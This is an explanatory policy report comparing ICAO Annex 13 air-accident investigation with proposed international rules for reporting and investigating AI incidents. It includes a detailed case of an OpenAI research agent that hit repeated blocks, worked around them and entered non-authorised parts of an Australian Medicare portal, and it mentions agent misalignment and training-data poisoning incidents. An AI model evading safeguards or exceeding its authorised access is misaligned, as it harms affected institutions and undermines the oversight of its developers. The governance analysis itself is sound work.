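# Annex 13 air accident investigation as a model for exchanging information on AI incidents between countries

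## What Annex 13 is and why it is compared with AI incident exchange

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out rules for investigating air accidents and incidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that adopts it, has 193 member states, so almost every government works from the same procedure. The procedure covers whom to notify, who investigates, who may send experts, and how the evidence and the report are handled. Countries have no such shared procedure for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes harm or nearly does. Researchers and officials who want one often use aviation as a starting point.

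### The treaty and the Annex

Governments concluded the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago on 7 December 1944 (full text in the UK Treaty Series, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1953). Under Article 1, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 17, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. Together these articles create a problem for accident investigation, because when an airliner crashes in a foreign country, only that country's police, courts and investigators have authority at the site.

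Article 26 sets the minimum duties when an aircraft of one member state has an accident in another's territory that involves death or serious injury, or that indicates a serious technical defect in the aircraft or in air navigation facilities. The state where the accident happens must open an inquiry, let the state of registration appoint observers, and send that state the report and findings. It must also follow the procedure that ICAO recommends, but only "so far as its laws permit".

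Article 26 sets no deadline and imposes no duty to publish. It gives no rights to the country that designed the aircraft or to countries whose citizens died on board. It also does not apply when an airliner crashes in the country where it is registered, whoever built it.

The detailed procedure is based on Article 37, which directs ICAO to adopt international standards and recommended practices on subjects including accident investigation. Under Article 54, ICAO's Council, which now has 36 member states, adopts these rules and designates them as Annexes to the Convention. The Council can therefore change an Annex without a new treaty.

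The foreword to ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of rule. Standards use the verb "shall"; ICAO regards their uniform application as necessary for safety or regularity, and states "will conform" to them. Recommended Practices use "should"; ICAO regards them as desirable, and states "will endeavour to conform" to them.

A Standard binds states by default, but any state can decide for itself to depart from it, provided it does so openly. Under Article 38, a state that finds a Standard impracticable, or thinks it necessary to do things differently, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When ICAO amends a Standard and a state does not follow the amendment, the state has 60 days to give notice. The Council then passes the notice to every other member. For Recommended Practices, the foreword only invites notice, and only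 where the difference matters for the safety of air navigation.

### Why the duties in Article 26 are firmer

Under a Council resolution of 13 April 1951, a state cannot use Article 38 to avoid holding an Article 26 inquiry. The Council passed the resolution two days after it first adopted Annex 13, and ICAO still reprints it in the foreword. It recommends the Annex as the procedure for Article 26 inquiries into accidents involving death or serious injury, on the understanding that states may deviate from any provision of the Annex under Article 38. In Article 26 cases, however, they must still open the inquiry, give the state of registration the chance to appoint observers, and send it the report and findings.

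The duties in Article 26 come from the Convention itself. Article 38 lets states depart from ICAO's standards but not from the Convention's own articles, so a state that wants to be free of Article 26 would have to get the Convention amended or leave it. The foreword to Annex 13 bars the Annex from contravening Article 26 but allows it to deal with matters that Article 26 leaves out, mainly the rights of other countries.

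### One flight, five states

In a hypothetical accident, a jet runs off the runway while landing in Portugal, and a passenger breaks a leg. The jet is registered in Ireland and leased by an airline based in Latvia. A Canadian company is responsible for its type design, and a plant in the United States did the final assembly. Annex 13 gives each of these five countries a named role.

| Role | Which country holds it | In the example |
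|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | The country in whose territory the accident or incident happens | Portugal |
| State of Registry | The country whose register lists the aircraft | Ireland |
| State of the Operator | The country where the airline has its principal place of business | Latvia |
| State of Design | The country with jurisdiction over the organization responsible for the type design | Canada |
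| State of Manufacture | The country with jurisdiction over the organization responsible for final assembly | United States |

The State of the Operator has a separate role only when an airline flies a leased, chartered or interchanged aircraft registered in another country, and the airline's own government has taken over at least some of the registering state's duties.

Article 26 obliges Portugal to hold an inquiry and entitles Ireland to send observers and receive the report. It gives no rights to Latvia, Canada or the United States. Their right to send an accredited representative, a qualified person appointed by one country to take part in another's investigation, comes only from the Annex. Portugal could in principle notify a difference against that right, but not against Ireland's rights under Article 26. This is a little perverse, because the engineers who understand the aircraft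 are likely to be in Canada and the United States, while Ireland may have little connection to it beyond having registered it.

The broken leg affects how Annex 13 classifies the event. The Annex defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains structural damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. This must happen between the time anyone boards with the intention of flight and the time everyone has left the aircraft. A fracture counts as a serious injury unless it is a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. If the passenger had only bruised a knee and the damage had been limited to burst tyres, the event would not have been an accident. It could still have been a serious incident if the circumstances indicated a high probability of an accident. According to ICAO's note to the definition, the difference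 between an accident and a serious incident lies "only in the result". Any other event in the aircraft's operation that affects or could affect safety is classified simply as an incident.

Countries share definitions but still keep separate records of the same accident. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) points out that when an aircraft registered in one state and operated by an airline from a second crashes in a third, a fatal accident may appear in three authorities' files, under three identifiers and with three different death tolls.

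These rules apply only to civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes "state aircraft", which include those in military, customs and police service. If the jet in Portugal had been an air force transport, neither Article 26 nor the Annex would have applied.

### Prevention, and independence from the regulator

Under paragraph 3.1 of the Annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Under the Annex's definitions, identifying a cause does not assign fault. Prosecutors and courts can still pursue the airline or the pilot in separate proceedings. The usual justification is that crews, mechanics and manufacturers tell more to an investigator who cannot punish them.

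Under paragraph 3.2, each state must establish an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of any other body that could interfere. A regulator may have certified the aircraft, licensed the airline and supervised the airport, so its own decisions can be among the causes of an accident. States run the investigations themselves and have agreed to admit each other's investigators. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that ICAO normally takes part only if the responsible state asks for help, and then acts as an observer or clarifies the rules.

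### How the rules grew

ICAO's accident investigation specialists drafted the first recommendations in 1946 and 1947, and the Council adopted the Annex, titled *Aircraft Accident Inquiry*, on 11 April 1951. The countries that build aircraft gained their role later. In 1962 ICAO's Assembly in Rome urged states to notify the State of Manufacture of accidents where appropriate, and asked the Council to study how that state's experts could help. The second edition, adopted in November 1965, set out the State of Manufacture's rights and obligations.

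The objective of an investigation first appears in the record of amendments in 1975, alongside rights for countries whose citizens had died. A large revision in March 1994 strengthened the position of the States of Design and Manufacture and added rules on investigating serious incidents and on keeping judicial proceedings separate from the safety investigation. The requirement for an independent authority dates only from 2016.

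The ICAO Council adopted the current, 13th edition in March 2024, and since 26 November 2026 it has also covered certain remotely piloted aircraft. A further amendment, which ICAO announced in March 2026, includes guidance for states with a conflict of interest and will apply from November 2028. Several features that the system's admirers would now call essential are thus decades younger than the treaty. An AI arrangement could likewise start with a thin first version, but improvements may come slowly.

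### Why AI researchers look to aviation

The comparison began with record-keeping. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), aviation's success inspired volunteers to build databases of AI failures, but these databases have no investigators and depend mainly on press coverage. Others want to adopt aviation's approach to investigation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports Chatzipanagiotis's legal argument that the European Union's reporting scheme for AI incidents should separate reporting from liability and create independent investigation authorities, as aviation does. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites Annex 13 as a precedent for investigating near misses without blame. Aviation is a model only for responding to incidents. For checking whether states keep to agreed limits on AI capability, *Beyond Training* considers arms control the closer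 analogy.

An Australian case shows how little countries now have in place for exchanging information about AI incidents. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later, and word reached the prime minister's office nine days after it was sent.

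The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that notice of the breach had taken "way too long" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He dated the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents are a better source for the date. No agreement between the two countries set a deadline for giving notice or named an office to receive it.

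Some laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the European Union's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes both rules in a wider survey of frameworks for AI incidents. It finds that the frameworks as a whole are inconsistent in how they define, classify and report incidents, although New York has adopted California's definition. Such laws establish what a company must tell a regulator, but not what one government must tell another.

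The Medicare case caused trouble even though it involved only two countries. The United States was both the developer state, with jurisdiction over the company that built the model, and the deployer state, with jurisdiction over the company that ran it. Australia was the affected state, where the harm occurred. An incident can easily involve more countries. If a US company builds a model, a firm in Singapore runs it on servers in Ireland, and the model destroys patient records in Kenya, Ireland is the hosting state, the country with jurisdiction over the computers.

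Aviation's roles only partly fit this case. The developer state resembles the State of Design and the deployer state the State of the Operator, but there are two States of Occurrence, because the machine acted in Ireland and the damage is in Kenya. There is no State of Registry. An aircraft on an international flight must display its registration marks, and under Article 21 any member state can demand the details of its ownership. Investigators in Nairobi would have no such marks, and the logs they needed would be on systems in other countries. No agreed rule obliges Singapore, Ireland or the United States to tell Kenya anything, or entitles Kenya to examine the logs. *Physical AI* (2026) includes reliable identification of models and systems among the things practical cooperation would need.

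The exemption for military aircraft in Article 3 of the Chicago Convention is awkward to apply to AI, because the same model can serve an army and a hospital at the same time. When Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for international escalation on ten incidents, the one involving military targeting failed the scope check because the criteria defer to exemptions in existing regulation.

### Warning, sharing information and investigating

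Proposals for "AI incident exchange" often run together three activities that Annex 13 keeps mostly in separate chapters.

Chapter 4, on notification, covers warnings. A warning has to be fast but can be incomplete, because the recipient needs only enough information to protect itself. Sending one requires a threshold, a contact point that somebody watches, and very little trust. OpenAI's email of 10 September was a late warning, sent to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The channel for AI-related incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) could carry warnings without committing either side to anything more.

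Sharing information means handing over facts so that others can learn from them. In aviation this includes the data reports that investigating states send to ICAO under Chapter 7, in a common format that allows comparison across many events. What a report includes depends on the sender or the format, and the recipient usually cannot check it against the evidence. Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for separating incidents that call for international coordination from those that warrant only support or shared information.

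Investigation, which Chapter 5 governs, is much more demanding. Investigators need the authority to secure evidence, question the people involved and reach an independent finding on causes. Australia opened an inquiry into the Medicare breach, but its remit included whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, a question that paragraph 3.1 would exclude from a safety investigation. OpenAI also held most of the evidence. According to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing twelve days after the email.

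## Deciding which events to report and telling the other states

Chapter 4 of ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the current edition of Annex 13, sets out the notification rules in only four pages, and much of what they require could apply to AI with small changes. The choice of which events should trigger a notification and the assumption that a government already knows about the event are harder to carry over.

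### Who must tell whom

Under paragraph 4.1, the State of Occurrence must notify the States of Registry, Design and Manufacture and the State of the Operator "with a minimum of delay" and by the quickest suitable means. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft is a turbojet or has a maximum mass above 2,250 kg. After the hypothetical runway accident in Portugal, the Portuguese authority would have to notify its counterparts in Ireland, Latvia, Canada and the United States, as well as ICAO.

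Annex 13 sets no deadline in hours for notifying other states. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce, but it encourages people to use all the time allowed.

Notifications under paragraph 4.1 go to states with a connection to the aircraft. Countries that lost citizens or whose airlines fly the same type are not on the list. The paragraph therefore covers the states best able to help explain an accident, but does less for others exposed to the same fault. An AI arrangement may need a longer list, because a defect in a model exists in every copy of it. The country that would benefit most from a warning may have no link to the first incident except that its companies run the same version.

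If the State of Occurrence is unaware of a serious incident, the State of Registry or the State of the Operator must notify it, the State of Design and the State of Manufacture. Suppose the crew of the Latvian airline nearly run out of fuel over Portugal, land safely at home and report the incident only to their employer. Portugal would have no way of knowing about it until notified.

This reverse duty covers serious incidents and incidents that a state will investigate, but not accidents, presumably because a government rarely fails to notice a crash on its own soil. But a government can easily miss an AI agent copying its files, so an AI version of the rule would have to cover completed harm as well as near misses.

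When an aircraft crashes in the country that registered it and that country opens an investigation, paragraph 4.8 requires it to notify the States of the Operator, Design and Manufacture, and ICAO under the same conditions. The same rule applies when the State of Registry investigates an accident on the high seas. Article 26 of the Chicago Convention has no comparable rule for domestic crashes, so the foreign engineers who designed the aircraft learn of these crashes only because of the Annex.

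Many AI incidents will resemble a domestic crash, with all the harm in one country. For example, an American model used in a Chinese hospital might make errors that injure patients there. The United States would still have an interest in hearing about it, because its own hospitals may use the same model. A government could find this the most awkward kind of notice to send, because it would be telling a rival about a failure at home that the rival would not otherwise discover.

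### What the message contains

Paragraph 4.2 of Annex 13 lists thirteen items to include in the notification to other states. The message begins with a code for the type of event (ACCID, SINCID or INCID) and identifies the aircraft by manufacturer, model, registration marks and serial number. It also includes the owner and operator, the time, position and route, the numbers of dead and seriously injured, what is known about the event, and any dangerous goods on board. The State of Occurrence must also say how far it intends to investigate. ICAO removed the pilot's name from the list in 2010.

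The state sending the message must include whatever information is readily available and may not delay the message because details are missing. Under paragraph 4.4, it must send the missing details as soon as possible. It writes in whichever ICAO working language suits the recipient, unless translation would cause undue delay.

ICAO also publishes the addresses of national investigation authorities so that the message reaches the right people. On the aviation industry's message network, a sender can reach a given country's accident investigators by combining the standard designator YLYX with a four-letter location code. The message must include a way to contact the investigator-in-charge "at any time". According to a note, more than one means of communication may be appropriate.

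ICAO recommends that states acknowledge the notifications they receive. Under paragraph 4.6, they must send the State of Occurrence any relevant information they have about the aircraft and its crew as soon as possible. They must also say whether they will appoint an accredited representative and, if that person is travelling, when to expect them. The State of the Operator must send details of dangerous goods with a minimum of delay, which matters to firefighters and investigators at the wreck. If an aircraft has an accident in its home state, paragraph 4.10 requires the other states to send information about the aircraft and crew only on request.

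Most of the thirteen items have an AI counterpart. The message could give the name and version of the model, the companies that built and ran it, the systems it reached and the time of the incident. The closest counterpart to dangerous goods would be what the system can still do, such as use passwords it has collected or reach other networks. The developer state could reply with what is already known about that version's faults.

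However, paragraph 4.6 covers only information "available to" the state. Aviation regulators already have a lot of information about an aircraft type because they certified it, but a government that has never examined an AI model has little to send until it asks the company.

### Near misses

A state must notify other states of every accident and serious incident, but of a lesser incident only if the state is going to investigate it. Whether other states hear about most near misses therefore depends on whether those incidents are classified as serious.

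Attachment C, which is guidance rather than a Standard, gives a two-step test. The investigator first asks whether there is a credible scenario in which the event would have become an accident. If so, the investigator looks at the defences still working between the event and the accident, such as crew training, air traffic control, cockpit alerts and backup systems. If several remained, and all of them would have had to fail together, the event is an incident. If few or none remained, or only luck prevented the accident, it is a serious incident.

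Suppose an airliner starts its take-off run while a truck is crossing the runway, and nobody is hurt. If the controller spots the truck early and stops the aircraft while it is still at walking pace, the event is probably an ordinary incident, because the pilots could still have seen the truck and had runway left in which to stop. If nobody notices the truck and the aircraft clears it by a few metres, the event is a serious incident.

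Attachment C also lists examples, including near collisions that required an avoiding manoeuvre, take-offs from a closed or occupied runway, fires that the crew put out, emergency use of oxygen by the flight crew, and fuel levels so low that the pilot had to declare an emergency. The list is not exhaustive, and an event on it may not count as a serious incident if effective defences remained. For unmanned aircraft, the guidance gives more weight to whether someone could have been killed or seriously injured than to the loss of the aircraft.

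Counting the remaining defences would suit AI incidents well, but no single party may be able to do it. After an intrusion by an AI agent, the victim knows which of its own barriers held, while the developer knows whether its monitoring would have stopped the agent an hour later. This is a reason to send a first message before the incident has been classified.

### What triggers a report under current AI rules

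Existing AI rules mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happen. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Like paragraph 4.2 of Annex 13, Article 73 lets the provider send an incomplete report and complete it later. It also requires national authorities to pass serious incidents on to the European Commission, which is the closest thing in current AI law to a notice from one government to another. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk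 systems in its Digital Omnibus package, so Article 73 may apply to a given provider later than the original Act specifies.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models commit to managing systemic risks, including by reporting incidents. The code's safety chapter lists four high-risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control.

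California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has a very high general threshold. It counts harm from a catastrophic risk when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Other triggers are narrower. One covers the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, but Gomez and colleagues point out that the theft becomes reportable only once death, injury or property damage has followed. By their reading, the only trigger that doesn't require proven harm is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls.

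Annex 13 requires Portugal to notify four other governments when one passenger breaks a leg. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm, which could fall below both of SB 53's general thresholds. Legislators may have had good reasons for this, since too much reporting can overwhelm both small companies and regulators. But a threshold that suits reports to a state's emergency office may not suit warnings to another country.

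China's nearest equivalent is its measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. They give operators of critical information infrastructure one hour to report a relatively major incident, and most other network operators four hours. These deadlines are far shorter than the American or European ones. But the operator of the affected network has to make the report, so the Chinese government would be more likely to learn of an attack on a Chinese system than of damage a Chinese model caused to a system abroad.

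American and Chinese officials who agreed to tell each other about "serious AI incidents" would thus start with very different sets of reports.

### Testing triggers against real incidents

Gomez and colleagues examined whether such triggers catch the events they should. They compared escalation rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety with the new AI laws, drew up eight criteria, and applied these to ten documented incidents and some variations.

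| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did an AI system help cause the event? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exemption, such as a military one, cover it? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with CBRN weapons, did someone steal weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| 5. Harm | Has harm of a recognised kind occurred, and has it reached the top two of five severity levels? |
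| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

Events that meet criterion 3 or cause severe harm that spreads across borders go straight to "escalate". Near misses usually lead to an "alert", which means that other countries should receive information or support. All other events are classified as "discard".

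Under the criteria, five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate": an AI-assisted cyber-espionage campaign by a state, a wave of non-consensual deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a cluster of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence, and the poisoning of training data in a system of several AI agents. Two were classified as alerts: a database exposure on a platform for AI agents and a case of strategic misalignment in an autonomous agent. The other three were discarded: an alleged ricin plot, military targeting, and a case in which a credible warning sign was not escalated.

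The database exposure is closest to an aviation near miss. The actual harm was low, at level 2 or 3 of 5, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the exposure, so the event met criterion 8. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a general trigger like criterion 8. Gomez and colleagues find that most triggers in both laws require confirmed harm, even for dangers where the developer sees the cause but never the effect. For example, a company may see its model help someone with a weapon, but it will not see what that person does next.

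They would allow escalation before harm when the time to intervene is short, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the cause and the result. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

The study's evidence is weak in places. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, so a high rate of sensible answers is better evidence that the criteria are coherent than that they would work for other people. The discarded ricin case is also a concern, because the criteria list help with weapons as grounds for immediate escalation. A mere allegation may not be enough to establish that AI was a cause, and a government would face the same uncertainty in the first days.

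The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the deepfakes and the psychological harm. It reports that grouping many small cases lifted both over the severity threshold, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the criteria have no method for combining those scores. Human judgement seems to have played some part in placing them over the threshold.

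Still, the two cases show a limit of any system modelled on Chapter 4. A crash happens at a particular time and place, but some harms from AI have no clear start that would prompt a notification. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They suggest that companies measure this harm continuously and escalate when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Between governments, this would look more like regularly exchanging statistics than sending a notification.

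### The Medicare breach, day by day

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a good test case for an aviation-style reporting duty because both parties have published accounts and largely agree on the facts.

At a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had run into repeated blocks, looked for ways around them and got into parts of the portal it was not authorised to enter, where it read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He objected to the delay and to receiving notice through a public mailbox. The official transcript dates the breach to 18 June, while ABC News reported 18 July. The June date fits the tabled documents, which put the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

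According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or credentials, or kept lasting access.

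In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that summarises OpenAI's statement and press reports, a review that followed an earlier incident at the AI company Hugging Face uncovered the breach. OpenAI delayed telling the agencies because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give them a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

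| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the inbox for public tip-offs at 2.42 a.m. | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep at 2.12 p.m. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and alerts the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
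| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details, according to Bot Mutiny | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Under paragraph 4.1, Australia would normally have sent the notification, as the country where the event happened. Since Australia did not know about the event, the reverse duty would have required the United States, which had jurisdiction over the operator, to notify Australia. That duty would have started to make a difference around 12 August. A requirement to act with a minimum of delay could have saved up to 29 days, because paragraph 4.2 rules out waiting to complete the investigation, which was OpenAI's reason for the delay. The company could have sent most of what its email contained, including the affected page and the method of entry, while its engineers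 kept working.

No notification rule could have shortened the first 54 days, because until August nobody appears to have known what the agent had done. An aviation accident is usually obvious when it happens. With AI agents, the developer's monitoring has to detect the incident, and in this case it did so only weeks later.

Australia was also slow. Staff spent several days validating the report, which is reasonable for an unexpected claim from a stranger. But the email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and nobody accepted the offer for twelve days. Following ICAO's recommendation to acknowledge receipt would have put the two sides in touch on 11 September. A notification office with a published address and someone on duty would have avoided the day and a half that the email went unread.

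Informal contact between senior people did not supply the missing information. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister that month, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and later recalled that Altman had not mentioned the matter, according to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny.

It is less clear whether the breach was serious enough to report. Under the test in Attachment C, the credible worse outcome would be the agent moving from a statistics portal into systems holding personal records. According to Albanese's information, the wider Services Australia network showed no sign of compromise, which suggests that some defences held. But the agent could run its own instructions on a government server, and no one stopped it. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the case would be an escalation if evading blocks without the developer's knowledge counts as loss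 of control, and probably a near-miss alert if it does not. The Australian government would have been notified in either case.

The current AI laws would probably not have done so. California's SB 53 seems not to apply, because nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the European market, but this was an internal research agent that broke into an Australian website. If SB 53 had applied, its 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote, but the report would have gone to an office in Sacramento.

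### When a company holds the facts

Annex 13 binds states, so an airline that has a serious incident abroad has no duty under Chapter 4 to notify the foreign government. The airline's own state must send the notice, which it can do only if domestic law requires the airline to report the incident. Aviation also has these domestic requirements, and ICAO strengthened its provisions on mandatory incident reporting systems in 2001.

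In the Medicare breach, an agreement between Canberra and Washington modelled on paragraph 4.1 would not have helped if OpenAI had no duty to inform Washington. An AI arrangement needs a domestic rule that makes companies report incidents to their own government soon after discovering them. The rule must cover at least every event that the government has to report to other states. Otherwise a government could be required to report events it does not know about.

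Alternatively, companies can notify the affected state directly, as OpenAI did. This is quicker, because the engineers who found the problem can describe it, and no government can withhold the news for diplomatic reasons. But it also lets the company decide what is worth reporting, and in this case OpenAI decided late. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). OpenAI had already offered, in its apology of 28 September, to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such events.

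An American company could plausibly notify an allied government directly. It seems much less likely that an American laboratory would email a Chinese ministry about a flaw in a Chinese network, or that a Chinese laboratory would write to the American government, without first asking its own government. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September will therefore probably depend on what each government requires its own companies to report.

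## Deciding who leads the investigation and who may take part

Chapter 5 of Annex 13 nearly always gives the lead to the country where the aircraft came down, and requires it to admit experts from several others. This works because the wreck and much of the evidence are in that country. In an AI incident, the country that suffers the harm may have very little evidence to examine.

### Which country leads

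Under paragraph 5.1, the State of Occurrence must open an investigation into an accident and is responsible for conducting it. The same duty applies to a serious incident if the aircraft's maximum mass exceeds 2,250 kg. ICAO only recommends investigating serious incidents involving lighter aircraft. Portugal therefore leads the investigation of the hypothetical runway accident.

Portugal appoints an investigator-in-charge. Under paragraph 5.6, this investigator has unhampered access to and unrestricted control over the wreckage, the flight recorders and the air traffic records. Portugal's investigation authority decides how extensive the investigation will be, depending on the safety lessons it expects to learn.

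Portugal may delegate all or part of the investigation to another state or a regional investigation organization, if the other side agrees. Attachment F, which is guidance, gives two usual reasons for delegating: the other state is better placed to investigate, or the State of Occurrence lacks the resources or skills. It recommends a formal agreement for delegating a whole investigation, while an informal understanding may be enough for part of one. A state that takes over the whole investigation also issues the Final Report. If it takes over only a part, the State of Occurrence usually remains responsible for the whole.

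Under Annex 13, a state can delegate the work of conducting an investigation but not the responsibility for opening it. If Portugal delegated an investigation, it would still have to use every means to facilitate it. If new evidence turned up after the investigation closed, the state that had conducted it would need Portugal's consent to reopen it.

The Netherlands led the investigation into the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 because Ukraine had delegated it. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019), a comparison of aviation safety with computer security, describes delegation as open to countries connected to the flight, such as its origin, its destination or the airline's home. However, paragraph 5.1 of Annex 13 allows delegation to any state, provided both states agree.

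If nobody can establish that an accident happened in any state's territory, paragraph 5.3 gives the lead to the State of Registry, and the states nearest the scene must give what help they can. If the jet had crashed in the middle of the Atlantic, Ireland would have had to investigate. Because the jet was leased, guidance in Attachment A suggests that Latvia, after consulting Ireland, should then have accepted all or part of the responsibility.

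Paragraph 5.2, a recommendation, covers accidents in countries that are outside the Chicago Convention and do not intend to investigate under the Annex. The State of Registry, or failing that another state connected to the aircraft, should try to investigate with that country, or alone if that country won't cooperate. This seldom matters in aviation because the Convention has 193 member states. It would matter a great deal for an AI agreement that began with two members, since nearly every country where harm might occur would be outside it.

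### When the responsible state does nothing

Under paragraph 5.1.3, if the State of Occurrence neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, other states may ask in writing to take over. The State of Registry comes first, followed by the State of the Operator and then the States of Design and Manufacture. If the State of Occurrence consents, or does not reply within 30 days, the state that asked should investigate "with such information as is available". A refusal within the 30 days appears to end the process, because the paragraph covers only consent and silence. The provision is a Recommended Practice, so a state that ignores it does not breach a Standard.

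According to a note to the paragraph, a requesting state that takes over the investigation does not necessarily gain the right to access the site, the wreckage or other information in the country where the accident happened. It would have to work from what it already held, such as maintenance records, the manufacturer's data and whatever the aircraft had transmitted before the crash. That might be enough for some kind of report, but probably not for a confident finding on causes.

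With AI the position would often be reversed. The model and the logs usually stay with the developer or the company that runs the system, so American investigators could learn a lot about what an American model did abroad without help from the country it harmed. In the Medicare breach, for instance, OpenAI held most of the evidence. An affected state that led the investigation would have authority over little beyond its own damaged systems. An AI agreement that copied only Annex 13's rule on who leads would therefore not help that state much. The agreement would also need the rules on who must give information to the lead state.

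ICAO's amendment for November 2028 will not require a state to give up the lead in an investigation, even when the state's own conduct is in question. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), which describes the draft amendment, delegation in such cases stays voluntary and the draft offers only guidance on it.

### What an accredited representative may do

Under paragraph 5.18, the States of Registry, Design and Manufacture and the State of the Operator may each appoint an accredited representative, who normally comes from that state's own accident investigation authority. Paragraph 5.25 entitles the representative to take part in all aspects of the investigation, and in particular to:

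- visit the scene
- examine the wreckage
- obtain witness information and suggest areas of questioning
- have full access to all relevant evidence as soon as possible
- receive copies of all pertinent documents
- take part in read-outs of recorded data
- take part in work away from the scene, such as tests, simulations and component examinations
- attend progress meetings, including deliberations on causes and safety recommendations
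- make submissions on any element of the investigation

The investigator-in-charge remains in control, and local procedures determine the form of participation. Portugal can start collecting evidence before the foreign experts arrive. The representatives can argue about the causes but have no vote under the Annex.

In return, paragraph 5.26 requires accredited representatives to give the lead state all the relevant information they have. They may not disclose the progress or findings of the investigation without the lead state's consent, though a note allows them to report to their own governments so that those governments can take urgent safety action. If a Canadian representative learned in Lisbon that a brake valve was defective, Canada could act on it long before the Final Report was published.

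If the lead state specifically asks one of the four states to take part in investigating an accident involving an aircraft over 2,250 kg, that state must appoint a representative.

Companies have no independent right to take part in an investigation. Under paragraph 5.19, the State of Registry or the State of the Operator must appoint at least one adviser proposed by the airline. Under paragraph 5.20, the States of Design and Manufacture may appoint advisers proposed by the companies responsible for the design and final assembly. Advisers work under the accredited representative's supervision and have the same duties as the representative to share information and keep it confidential. If neither state in one of these pairs sends a representative, ICAO recommends that the lead state directly invite the company concerned.

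The engineers who understand a machine best usually work for a company that the findings could embarrass. Annex 13 lets them assist a public official who supervises them. This puts an official between the company and the lead state, though the conflict of interest remains. AI investigations will need something similar, because few people outside a developer know how its model was trained.

Other countries can take part on narrower terms.

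| Country | Who it may send | What that person may do |
|---|---|---|
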